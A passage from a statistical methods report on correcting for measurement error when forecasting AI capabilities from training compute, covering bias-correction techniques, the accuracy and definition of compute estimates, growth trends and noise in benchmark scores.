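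Chalak and Kim reach a similar conclusion about American companies, using Tobin's *q*, the ratio of a firm's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, as a noisy measure of its investment opportunities. If Tobin's *q* is moderately accurate, cash flow raises investment and saving and lowers debt. Cash flow could have no effect on any of these only if Tobin's *q* had low reliability.

### Allowing for differential error

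All the bounds so far assume that the compute error is unrelated to ε, the part of the score that compute doesn't explain. If the two could be related to any degree, no bounds exist. Erickson shows that an analyst can recover them by setting a maximum, *U*, for the correlation between the error and ε. The maximum must be below *r*, the correlation between recorded compute and score. The true slope then lies between

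(*b*/*r*) × (*K* − √(*K*² − 1)) and (*b*/*r*) × (*K* + √(*K*² − 1)), where *K* = [*r* − √((*r*² − *U*²)(1 − *U*²))] / *U*².

| Maximum correlation between compute error and ε | Slope if *b* = 10 and *R*² = 0.8 | Slope if *b* = 10 and *R*² = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 12.5 | 10 to 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 to 12.6 | 9.4 to 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 to 12.8 | 7.5 to 44.2 |
| 0.7 | 9.5 to 13.2 | no bounds |
| 0.9 | no bounds | no bounds |

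With an *R*² of 0.8, even a correlation of 0.7 hardly changes the range. Classical error causes most of the uncertainty, because a tight fit limits the size of both the compute errors and the residuals. However, a good fit does not protect against an extremely high correlation, because the analyst's errors could then be producing the fit.

In the earlier example, the analyst raised compute estimates for models with surprisingly good scores, and the correlation between error and ε was 0.6. *R*² is 0.61, so the ordinary bounds are 10 to 16.4, with the true slope of 10 at the lower edge. Allowing for a correlation of up to 0.6 widens the bounds to 9.1 to 18.0. The ordinary bounds remain valid if the correlation is negative, meaning that analysts underestimate compute for models that do better than expected.

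Erickson suggests choosing *U* by considering what might influence both the compute error and the residual, ε. If the same unobserved factors explain at most 30% of the variance in compute errors and 40% of the variance in ε, the correlation between the two is at most √(0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.35.

### Correcting for a known error size

Regression calibration replaces each recorded value with the expected true value given that record, then runs the regression as usual. For a straight line, this is the same as multiplying the fitted slope by var(*w*) / (var(*w*) − var(*u*)). The frontier sample in the previous section had a recorded variance of 0.25 and an error variance of 0.09, so the correction multiplies the fitted slope of 6.4 by 0.25/0.16 to give 10.

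The result depends heavily on the assumed error. If the error's standard deviation were 0.2 OOM instead of 0.3, the corrected slope would be 7.6, and if it were 0.4 OOM, the slope would be 17.8. Analysts should therefore repeat the correction over a range of error sizes, especially for samples with a narrow spread of compute.

Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Random Measurement Error using Regression Calibration and Simulation-Extrapolation*, apply the method to blood pressure and kidney function in pregnant women. A single blood pressure reading had a reliability of about 0.6. Before correction, each extra 10 mmHg was associated with 1.18 more units of serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function (95% interval 0.14 to 2.23). Regression calibration raised the estimate to 2.04 and widened the interval to 0.23 to 3.91. Correcting the slope makes it less precise because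 dividing by λ also enlarges the random error.

In small samples, that loss of precision can outweigh the gain. In Nab and Groenwold's simulations with 125 observations and a reliability of 0.625, the slope's mean squared error was 0.015 without correction and 0.026 after regression calibration. Samples of frontier AI models are usually much smaller than 125. But the simulated outcome was very noisy, with an *R*² of 0.03, so the correction may be worthwhile even in smaller AI samples if scores follow compute closely.

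Deming regression, named after the statistician W. Edwards Deming, requires the ratio of two error variances instead of the size of either one. The ratio, δ, is the variance of errors in the outcome divided by the variance of errors in the predictor. The slope is

[var(*y*) − δ var(*w*) + √((var(*y*) − δ var(*w*))² + 4δ cov(*w*, *y*)²)] / (2 cov(*w*, *y*)).

As δ goes from infinity to zero, this slope goes from *b* to *b*/*R*², so choosing δ means choosing a slope within the reverse-regression bounds. In the running example, a compute error of 0.3 OOM implies a residual variance of about 15 in the scores. That makes δ about 168 and the slope 11.0, the same as with regression calibration.

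A common mistake is to count only the benchmark's own measurement error in the numerator of δ. If repeated runs of the benchmark vary by 1.5 points, the analyst might set δ to 2.25/0.09, or 25, and get a slope of 12.1. This slope is too high because δ leaves out the real differences between models with the same compute. Those differences also scatter the scores, and the method treats that extra scatter as error in the compute figures.

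Many software packages offer orthogonal regression, which sets δ to 1. This choice is unjustified here because the estimated slope depends on the units. The slope is 12.5 points per OOM when scores are entered as percentage points, but 10.0 points per OOM when the same scores are entered as fractions of 1.

### Simulation and Bayesian models

SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation, measures the damage from extra noise and uses it to infer the damage from the noise already in the data. The analyst must know or assume the variance of the existing error. Nab and Groenwold describe the procedure in these steps:

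1. Add random noise to the recorded predictor, with a variance of half the existing error variance, and refit the regression.
2. Repeat this 100 times and average the slopes.
3. Do the same with added variances of 1, 1.5 and 2 times the existing error variance.
4. Plot the average slopes against the amount of added noise, and fit a curve through them and the original slope.
5. Extend the curve back to an added variance of −1 times the existing one, which stands for data without error.

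In the frontier sample, the slope would fall from 6.4 to 5.4, 4.7, 4.2 and 3.7 as the analyst adds noise. A quadratic curve through these points, extended back to −1, gives 8.8. That recovers only about two-thirds of the lost slope, because the true slope falls faster with noise near zero error than the quadratic curve does. Nab and Groenwold also found that SIMEX was biased in their simulations whenever reliability was below 0.8. Its median bias across the scenarios was −12.8%, against 1.4% for regression calibration, which they recommend for sensitivity analysis.

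SIMEX works with almost any calculation that an analyst can rerun, including S-curves and chains of regressions, which the formulas for straight lines don't cover.

Many forecasters draw random compute values from a range around each estimate, refit the trend for every draw, and report the spread of the results. This resembles the first half of SIMEX. It increases the bias from measurement error instead of correcting it, because the recorded figures already contain errors and the draws add new ones. In the frontier sample, adding noise as large as the existing error would centre the results on 4.7, further from the true slope of 10 than the unadjusted 6.4.

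Rosenberg (2026), in *Reliable Panel Regression*, warns of a related problem in political science, where some indices come with sets of simulated values that express their uncertainty. Researchers run a regression on each set and average the results. Every set contains measurement noise, so the averaged slope is still too small, although the interval around it is wider.

A full Bayesian model avoids this by treating each AI model's true compute as an unknown and estimating it together with the slope. The analyst specifies how true compute varies across AI models, how recorded figures scatter around it, and how scores depend on it. Scores then help to estimate true compute. For example, the earlier frontier model had recorded compute 1 OOM above the mean and an expected true compute 0.64 OOM above it. If it also scores 10 points above average, and the true slope is 10 with a residual standard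 deviation of 5 points, its expected true compute rises to 0.71 OOM above the mean. The Bayesian model can also give each compute estimate its own error size, which is useful when a database grades its figures by confidence.

The weakness is that the data may provide little information about the size of the error. If all the distributions are normal, any λ between *R*² and 1 fits equally well, so the assumed prior for the error determines where in the resulting range the slope falls, however large the sample. An analyst who uses such a model should report how the slope changes under different priors.

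### A second measurement

If two people estimate the same models' compute independently, their errors should be unrelated, so any covariance between the two sets of estimates comes from the models' true compute. The analyst can then calculate the slope as cov(*w*₂, *y*) / cov(*w*₂, *w*₁), where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two estimates. Economists call this an instrumental variables (IV) estimate, and it doesn't require an assumption about the size of the errors. In the frontier sample, it gives 1.6/0.16, or 10.

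A well-known application concerns the effect of schooling on wages. Li (2025), in *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models*, reanalyses data on 147 pairs of identical twins, in which each twin reported both their own schooling and their sibling's. Regressing the difference in log wages on the self-reported difference in schooling gives an estimated return of about 9% per year of school. Using the siblings' reports as the second measurement raises the estimate to about 18%.

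The method undercorrects when the two errors are positively correlated, as they may be if two outsiders rely on the same press report about how many chips a company used. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 in the frontier sample, the covariance of the two estimates rises from 0.16 to 0.205 and the slope falls to 7.8. This is still closer to the true slope than 6.4, but the analyst would wrongly treat it as fully corrected. Estimating compute once from parameters and tokens and once from chip time would make shared errors less likely.

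Li also calculates a breakdown value for consistent misreporting. The conclusion that a year of schooling raises wages by at least 10% holds as long as self-reports deviate systematically from the truth by no more than 35.8%. However, a larger study of twins put the return at about 10%, and Li suspects that the small sample produced a higher figure by chance. Correcting for measurement error does not remove this kind of sampling error.

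When two measurements come from similar models, an analyst can allow for shared errors by estimating a range instead of a single value. Araujo and Possebom (2025), in *Potato Potahto in the FAO-GAEZ Productivity Measures*, do this for a study of how the introduction of the potato affected population growth in the Old World. The study used a United Nations database of land suitability, and two versions of that database disagree widely. The newer one gives China 700% more land suitable for potatoes. Araujo and Possebom let the errors be related to true suitability and positively related to each other, but assume they are unrelated to the unexplained part of population. The uncorrected estimate was 0.043, and their bounds are 0.029 to 0.229. Their 99% confidence interval extends down to zero, whereas the original study found a significant effect at that level. Successive versions of an AI compute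 database would also share errors, because a revision usually keeps many of the old sources and assumptions.

### From a slope to a forecast

Most of these methods bound or correct a slope. To get a forecast, the analyst multiplies the slope by the distance from the sample mean and then allows for the scatter of individual models. This allowance shrinks as the assumed slope rises, because the analyst attributes more of the observed scatter to errors in compute. The table shows the results for the running example, in points above the average score, and leaves out the sampling error in the fitted line.

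| λ | Slope | Score 2 OOM above the mean (95% range) | Score 4 OOM above the mean (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 (10 to 30) | 40 (30 to 50) |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 22 (15 to 30) | 44 (37 to 52) |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 25 (no scatter) | 50 (no scatter) |

For an extrapolation of two orders of magnitude, the ordinary interval for a single model covers the forecasts from every possible slope, but beyond about four orders of magnitude it does not. Measurement error therefore matters most for long extrapolations and for forecasts of an average or a trend, where the scatter of individual models largely cancels out.

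A Bayesian model can produce a forecast directly, including for a new model whose compute is uncertain. An analyst can also apply SIMEX to the forecast instead of the slope, which works better for straight-line trends. In the frontier sample, the uncorrected line reaches 20 points above average at 3.1 OOM above the mean. Adding noise equal to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the error variance moves that point to 3.7, 4.3, 4.8 and 5.4 OOM. These values lie on a straight line, and extending it back to zero error gives the correct value, 2.0 OOM.

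### Output gaps in real time

Economic policymakers have long had to act on badly measured predictors. One is the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its estimated trend, which central banks use to judge inflationary pressure. In *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (1999) compared estimates of the American gap based on data available at the time with later estimates for the same dates. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself and tended to persist. Real-time estimates were most biased around turning points in the business cycle, when mistaken policy does the most harm.

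If the revisions were classical errors with the same variance as the true gap, λ would be 0.5. But the revisions are larger at turning points, which classical errors would not be, so dividing by 0.5 would not correct the estimates.

Corrections to published statistics caused only a minority of the revisions. Most occurred because a trend is hard to estimate at the end of a series, where no later data show whether a recent rise is temporary. AI forecasters have the same difficulty when the newest models score above an established trend, and better compute figures would not resolve it.

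The output gap also shows how a good slope can still produce a poor forecast. Orphanides and van Norden, in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that many measures of the gap appear to predict inflation well once revised, but do much worse when estimated in real time. A forecaster has only the real-time figure. Combining it with a slope from cleaner data repeats the mistake described earlier of correcting the slope and then entering a noisy compute estimate.

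Progress since then has been modest. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that the negative bias in the Federal Reserve's real-time estimates from the 1980s has disappeared, but that revisions are still as large as the gap itself. Earlier research reported a bigger improvement since the mid-1990s because it compared the estimates with figures that predated the revisions made after the global financial crisis.

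### A workflow for slow-moving variables

Rosenberg combines several of these methods into a routine for political scientists, who often study slow-changing variables measured with a lot of error, such as a country's quality of government. They usually add fixed effects, a separate constant for each country and each year, to remove stable differences between countries and shocks common to all of them. Fixed effects also remove most of the real variation and leave most of the noise. This can shrink the estimated effect, but researchers tend to conclude from the drop that the differences they removed had produced the original estimate. The reliability of the remaining variation follows from the earlier formula for adding release date to a compute regression, with *A*, the share of the recorded variance that the fixed effects absorb, in place of *R*².

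The routine has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect both with country fixed effects and without them (the pooled estimate).
2. Calculate *A*, and find a defensible range for λ from repeated measurements, published studies or the index's own uncertainty estimates.
3. If both estimates have the same sign and the fixed-effects one is smaller, divide it by the remaining reliability and report a range that also includes the pooled estimate.
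4. If the signs differ, or the fixed-effects estimate is larger, report the fixed-effects result without such a range.

Rosenberg applies it to a study of whether better bureaucracy raises economic growth, using data from 163 countries. The pooled estimate is 0.184 and clearly significant, while the fixed-effects estimate is 0.153 and not significant (*p* = 0.158). Fixed effects absorb 77.5% of the variance in the bureaucracy index. With λ between 0.85 and 0.95, the reliability of the remaining variation is between 0.33 and 0.78, so the corrected effect is between 0.197 and 0.458. Including the pooled estimate gives a range of 0.184 to 0.458, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.01. The corrected estimate equals the pooled one at a breakdown value of λ = 0.962.

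Rosenberg correctly concludes that the insignificant result is no evidence against an effect, but the further claim that the data exclude zero is weaker. Dividing an insignificant estimate by a constant cannot make it significant, so the exclusion depends on the pooled estimate. The method assumes that the pooled estimate is too high and uses it as an upper bound. Here every corrected value is above that bound, so the pooled estimate has become the lower bound instead. Rosenberg acknowledges in an appendix that no value satisfies all the assumptions when they are applied strictly. The gap between 0.184 and 0.197 is small enough to be chance, but the pooled estimate still can't serve as independent evidence for a minimum effect.

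The result is also sensitive to differential error. A country's economic performance may influence how experts rate its bureaucracy. If the correlation between their errors and growth exceeds about 0.15 in either direction, the range includes zero.

When nobody can defend a value for λ, Rosenberg uses the variable's persistence instead. If a series is more stable than its errors could be, it must contain real information. If the recorded variable has a year-to-year correlation of ρ within countries, and its errors have a year-to-year correlation of at most ψ, the remaining reliability is at least (ρ − ψ) / (1 − ψ). In a study of whether natural resources promote authoritarian rule, ρ is 0.90, so the reliability is at least 0.67 even if ψ is as high as 0.7. Fixed effects had reduced the estimate to 24% of its pooled value. Noise alone could explain that drop only if the reliability were 0.24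 or lower, so measurement error does not account for the missing effect.

Of the six analyses Rosenberg re-examined, the correction overturned a null result only for bureaucracy and growth. AI analysts could use the same checks when they add a constant for each developer to a regression of scores on compute. The constants remove stable differences in skill between developers, but also much of the real variation in compute. This loss matters less if the errors persist, because the constants absorb persistent errors too. For example, an outsider might overestimate one company's chip utilisation by the same factor every time. In the bureaucracy example, if half of the error variance were persistent, the remaining reliability at λ = 0.85 would be 0.67 instead of 0.33.

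## How accurate training-compute figures are

Most of the worked examples so far have assumed an error of 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two, in each compute figure. That is too large for a well-documented open model and probably too small for a recent closed one. Many forecasters take their figures from Epoch AI's database, but only 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%) have a compute figure, according to *Records*, the guide to the database's fields. Each figure's accuracy depends mainly on how it was obtained.

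### Counting operations

The usual formula counts six operations per parameter for each training token. Two are the multiplication and addition for each parameter when the model processes the token. The other four are in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, so its training took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

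Epoch AI prefers this method when both inputs are available, because it needs no assumption about how efficiently the chips ran. The formula ignores some minor operations, but they have little effect on the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends how to count compute in its *Issue Brief*, which accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, or 0.02 OOM.

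Wrong inputs cause larger errors. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it uses a tenth of them, an analyst who enters the full count will overstate its compute tenfold. Some papers also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so an analyst who doesn't notice will understate the compute by half.

### Multiplying chips by time

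The hardware method depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips sustained. Meta used 1,720,320 A100-hours to train Llama 2 70B. An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion operations a second, so 40% utilisation would give 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations for the same model (70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens) gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, only 9% more.

Over the usual hardware utilization range of 30% to 50%, the estimate of Llama 2's training compute ranges from 5.8 × 10²³ to 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of 1.67, or 0.22 orders of magnitude (OOM). If nine in ten large runs fall within that utilization range, the error from assuming a middle value has a standard deviation of only about 0.07 OOM.

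Some runs fall well outside that range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should estimate compute under the EU's AI Act, include an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission puts its compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the operation-counting formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list, so its utilisation was probably far below 50%. If it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the most on the list, utilisation was about 16% and the Commission's figure is three times too high.

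A standard utilisation figure is even less reliable when training includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at tasks. The chips spend much of their time generating those attempts, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training at two Chinese developers. For RL they assume 5% to 20%, or 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a developer divides its chip time equally between ordinary training at 40% utilisation and RL at 10%, the average is 25%, so an analyst who assumes 40% throughout overstates the compute by 60%, or 0.2 OOM.

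Outsiders nearly always have to assume a value, because only 63 records (2%) in Epoch AI's database include this measure of utilisation. Other unreported details can matter more. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one V100 chip for a week, but not the arithmetic precision, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

### When the inputs are guesses

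For many closed models, analysts have to guess the number of chips, the training time or both, sometimes by comparison with typical runs of the period. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Some developers disclose only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points, according to Epoch AI's *AI models*.

Even for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, total compute is poorly documented. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips, based on information about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It describes the company's public statements as "often vague". An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 246 million hours produce 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP only if utilisation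 was 57%. At 30% to 50%, they produce 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶. Faster 8-bit arithmetic or an error in either number could explain the gap.

To infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI fits an S-curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the new model's score, and combines the results with anything it knows about the developer's chips. For the leading language models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models whose training methods were at least roughly as efficient as those of Meta's Llama 3 family.

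Regressing benchmark scores on compute figures that were themselves estimated from those scores would be circular. Suppose the curve rises by 10 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute, and a new model scores 5 points above the curve because its developer had better data. Estimating compute from the score gives a figure 0.5 OOM too high, which puts the model exactly on the curve. Such points make the fit look better than it should, so the reverse-regression bounds are too narrow. Analysts can avoid this by using the database's estimation-method field to exclude these figures.

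### From confidence labels to standard deviations

Epoch AI labels its records Confident, Likely or Speculative and, according to its *Changelog*, has defined these labels as 90% intervals since June 2024. The corrections in the previous section need a standard deviation instead. If errors are normally distributed around zero on the log scale, 90% lie within 1.645 standard deviations, so a figure that is within a factor of *k* of the truth 90% of the time has a log error with a standard deviation of log₁₀(*k*)/1.645.

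| Label | 90% range | Standard deviation (OOM) | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 0.29 | Published compute, or known chip time with an assumed utilisation |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 0.61 | Known chip time but unknown arithmetic precision |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 0.91 | Plausible ranges for undisclosed hardware and training time |

For a sample with mixed labels, the overall error is the square root of the average variance, not the average of the standard deviations. If half the models are Confident and half are Likely, the overall error is √((0.29² + 0.61²)/2), or 0.48 OOM.

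These numbers are rough. Epoch AI assigns the labels by judging how uncertain the inputs are, not by measuring the errors in past estimates. Each label describes the least certain of three fields (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a compute figure can be more certain than its label indicates. The Confident group is especially mixed. It includes totals published by developers, which may be almost exact, and estimates where only the utilisation is in doubt, for which 0.07 OOM is more realistic than 0.29.

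In the frontier sample used in earlier examples, recorded compute had a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM. Speculative figures with independent classical errors of 0.91 OOM would be spread more widely than that, even if every model had the same true compute. If a real sample of Speculative figures is this tightly clustered, either the errors are smaller than the label implies or the analysts have pulled their estimates towards values typical of the time.

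Developers can estimate their own training compute much more accurately than outsiders can. The European Commission expects them to know it to within 30%, or at most 0.15 OOM, even though they may have to estimate it before training ends. Most of the error in the worst public figures therefore comes from secrecy rather than from difficulty in measuring compute.

### What counts as training compute

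Two analysts with complete records could still report different totals if they counted different kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that Epoch's figures include pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The figures leave out supporting work such as generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model.

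The European Commission's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The rules exclude failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during RL. In distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, they also exclude the larger model's training. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model.

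Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data usually raises a model's total only modestly. For phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which adds 0.1 OOM. Counting the teacher's training compute can raise a distilled model's total far more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and needed only 3% of the compute. On a chart that counts only each model's own training, DistilBERT is 1.5 OOM to the left of BERT at almost the same height. If the analyst adds BERT's training compute to DistilBERT's, DistilBERT moves slightly to BERT's right.

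Experiments and unreleased models use more compute than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly different periods, are 22.6% and 12.3%. Counting all of that spending would multiply the totals by four to ten, but the increase in FLOP would be smaller because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

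Counting total development compute instead of final-run compute can change a trend's slope, because the ratio between the two varies from model to model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while its total development probably used more. A forecaster therefore has to choose a definition of training compute before ranking the two models by it.

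RL poses a different problem. Epoch AI includes it in training compute, but an operation used for RL may improve a model far more than one used for pre-training. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional reasoning training that used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That training added at most 0.04 OOM to the total, but together with more time to think when answering, it raised the GPQA Diamond score from 48% to 77%. Correcting for measurement error doesn't help here, because even an exact compute total could be a poor guide to the model's abilities.

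### Which kind of error is it?

The table classifies the main errors for a regression of scores on compute, with illustrative sizes from the cases above.

| Source of error | Size (OOM) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed chip numbers or training time | 0.6 to 0.9 | Classical |
| Standard utilisation for all large runs | About 0.07 | Berkson, but differential if better developers also run their chips more efficiently |
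| Arithmetic precision assumed from the model's year | Up to 0.6 | Berkson |
| Value borrowed from similar models | Depends on how similar they are | Berkson |
| Compute inferred from benchmark scores | 0.5 if a model scores 5 points above a curve rising 10 points per OOM | Differential |
| Synthetic data left out | Up to about 0.1 | Differential |
| Teacher model left out | 1.5 for DistilBERT | Differential |

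The last two rows are errors only if the forecaster wants a total that includes those activities. These errors are differential because the omitted compute improves the score, so the models whose compute the analyst understates most also score surprisingly well for their recorded compute.

The errors are also often shared between models. When Denain and Wu simulate the uncertainty in their estimates, they draw one set of utilisation assumptions at a time and apply it to every model, because they regard utilisation as mostly a feature of the market or the period. An error in Grok 3's figure would similarly carry over to Grok 4's. A simulation that draws a separate error for each model leaves out these shared errors.

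### Missing figures at the frontier

DeepMind published the parameter count and number of training tokens needed to calculate Chinchilla's training compute. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing either number, and the compute estimate for GPT-4 is rated Speculative. Compute figures are therefore least certain for the kind of model that forecasters most want to extrapolate from.

Some models have no compute figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023, only 44 of them with known compute. The database also omits models that companies never reveal, and it adds others only some time after training. An analyst who drops poorly documented models is left with few closed frontier models. Keeping them introduces errors of up to 0.9 orders of magnitude at the upper end of the compute range, where errors most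 affect the slope of the fitted trend.

Gaps in disclosure also make it hard to tell whether growth has slowed. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and more than a year later Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known. If the largest run had kept to the long-run trend of fivefold growth a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Either developers didn't train a model of that size, or they haven't disclosed enough for anyone to identify it.

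### How fast frontier compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (*g* = 0.70 OOM a year), with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold (0.60 to 0.78 OOM). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives an earlier estimate for frontier models of 4.8-fold a year, with an interval of 4.1 to 5.6.

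The choice of models can change the estimated growth rate by more than these intervals suggest. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, estimates that frontier compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowered the estimate to 3.3-fold. Defining the frontier as the ten largest models at any time gave growth of 5.3-fold a year since 2010, while an older definition based on distance from the average gave 3.7-fold.

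Independent errors in the compute figures distort a trend in compute over time less than they distort a regression of scores on compute, because compute is the outcome in the trend. In a sample of 50 models spread evenly over six years, an independent error of 0.61 OOM in each figure would add a standard error of about 0.05 OOM a year to the slope, but no bias. Epoch AI's 2024 intervals already include this uncertainty, because Epoch calculated them by refitting the trend to random resamples of the models, and noisy figures make the refitted slopes vary more.

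A small bias can remain because analysts choose frontier models by their *recorded* compute. A model with an overestimated figure is more likely to make the top five or ten, so the whole trend line is slightly too high. If errors have grown as companies disclose less, this excess has grown too, and the slope is slightly too steep.

A drift in the average error does more harm. If the figures were right on average in 2020 but rose steadily to twice the true values by 2026, the drift would add 0.30 orders of magnitude over six years, or 0.05 a year. A measured growth rate of fivefold a year would then really be about 4.5-fold. If the figures had drifted to three times the true values, it would be about 4.2-fold. A larger sample wouldn't reveal the drift, and neither would resampling, because every resample contains it.

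Several recent changes could cause a drift in either direction. RL has taken a growing share of chip time. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Analysts who apply pre-training utilisation to those chip-hours overstate the compute of recent models. So do analysts who infer compute from benchmark scores by comparison with older models, which were trained less efficiently. On the other hand, the missing runs may include some of the largest, and leaving out synthetic data and teacher models understates recent totals if the forecaster wants to count them.

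Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger, so a forecaster should allow for drift in both directions. Allowing for a twofold drift either way over six years widens the range for *g* from 0.60–0.78 to about 0.55–0.83 OOM a year, which is 3.5-fold to 6.8-fold annual growth.

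## Noise and inconsistent reporting in benchmark scores

In most capability regressions, benchmark scores are the outcome, so random errors in them don't bias the slope. But many errors systematically favour newer models or particular developers. Forecasters also use scores, and indices built from them, to predict results on other benchmarks, and in those regressions even random errors cause bias.

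### Luck in the choice of questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have written. If a model would answer a share *p* of all such questions correctly, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1.2 points at 97%.

The smaller error at 97% is misleading, because scores bunch together near the ceiling. Most capability models use the logit of a score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no ceiling. The standard error on that scale is 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), which grows as the score approaches 100%.

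| Score on 200 questions | Standard error (points) | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 97% | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 |

On a 200-question benchmark, the step from 97% to 98% is about as large in logits as the step from 50% to 60%, but it depends on two questions instead of 20. Near-perfect scores therefore carry little information about how capable a model is.

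The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, also fails when the score is near 100%. If a model answers all 200 questions correctly, the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 98.1% to 100% for the same result.

### Errors that more questions don't remove

Some benchmark answer keys contain errors. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and models never match them by chance, a model that knows 97% of the correct answers scores 92.2%, and one that knows 99% scores 94.1%. The true gap between the two models is 1.12 logits, but the gap between their scores is only 0.30. The errors barely affect comparisons in the middle of the range, but they make the best models look much more alike than they are. A score well above 95% on such a benchmark would suggest that the model had seen the faulty key.

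In early October, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced Benchmark Reviews, Epoch AI's programme to audit benchmarks for flaws. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported four new reviews, with one benchmark graded Verified and three graded Flawed. Another four benchmarks had too little information available for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common flaws are, but forecasters can't assume that a published benchmark is sound.

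Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark's questions or close copies of them. It raises scores without raising capability, and it tends to get worse as a benchmark ages. One check is to test the model on newer material. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI's researchers had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game almost ten years old, and then its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. Prior knowledge of the original therefore can't explain all of the model's success. However, the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show how much that knowledge helped.

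Testers also use different prompts, allow different tools and let models think for different lengths of time. The UK's AI Security Institute and the EvalEval Coalition are working on this problem (Ghosh, 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*). Direct comparisons of one model's scores between testers are scarce, but two versions of Epoch AI's capability index give an indirect indication of how far results can differ. Anthropic adapted the index for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version (Lifland, 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*) and 174 on the public index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

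The two versions share too little data for a direct comparison, so the 5.4-point gap between them doesn't measure testing error. Mixing them would still distort a forecast. The public index has been rising by 14 points a year, so adding Anthropic's figure to Epoch's series would make progress look nearly five months further along.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, chance alone moves each score by 3.5 points, and the developer publishes the five luckiest results. The published average is then about 2.6 points too high. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results. To reduce this bias, it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish scores good or bad. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models do this more.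 If so, the true gap between open and closed models is larger than the index shows.

Selective reporting makes a trend over time too steep only if the practice has grown.

### How benchmarks share one scale

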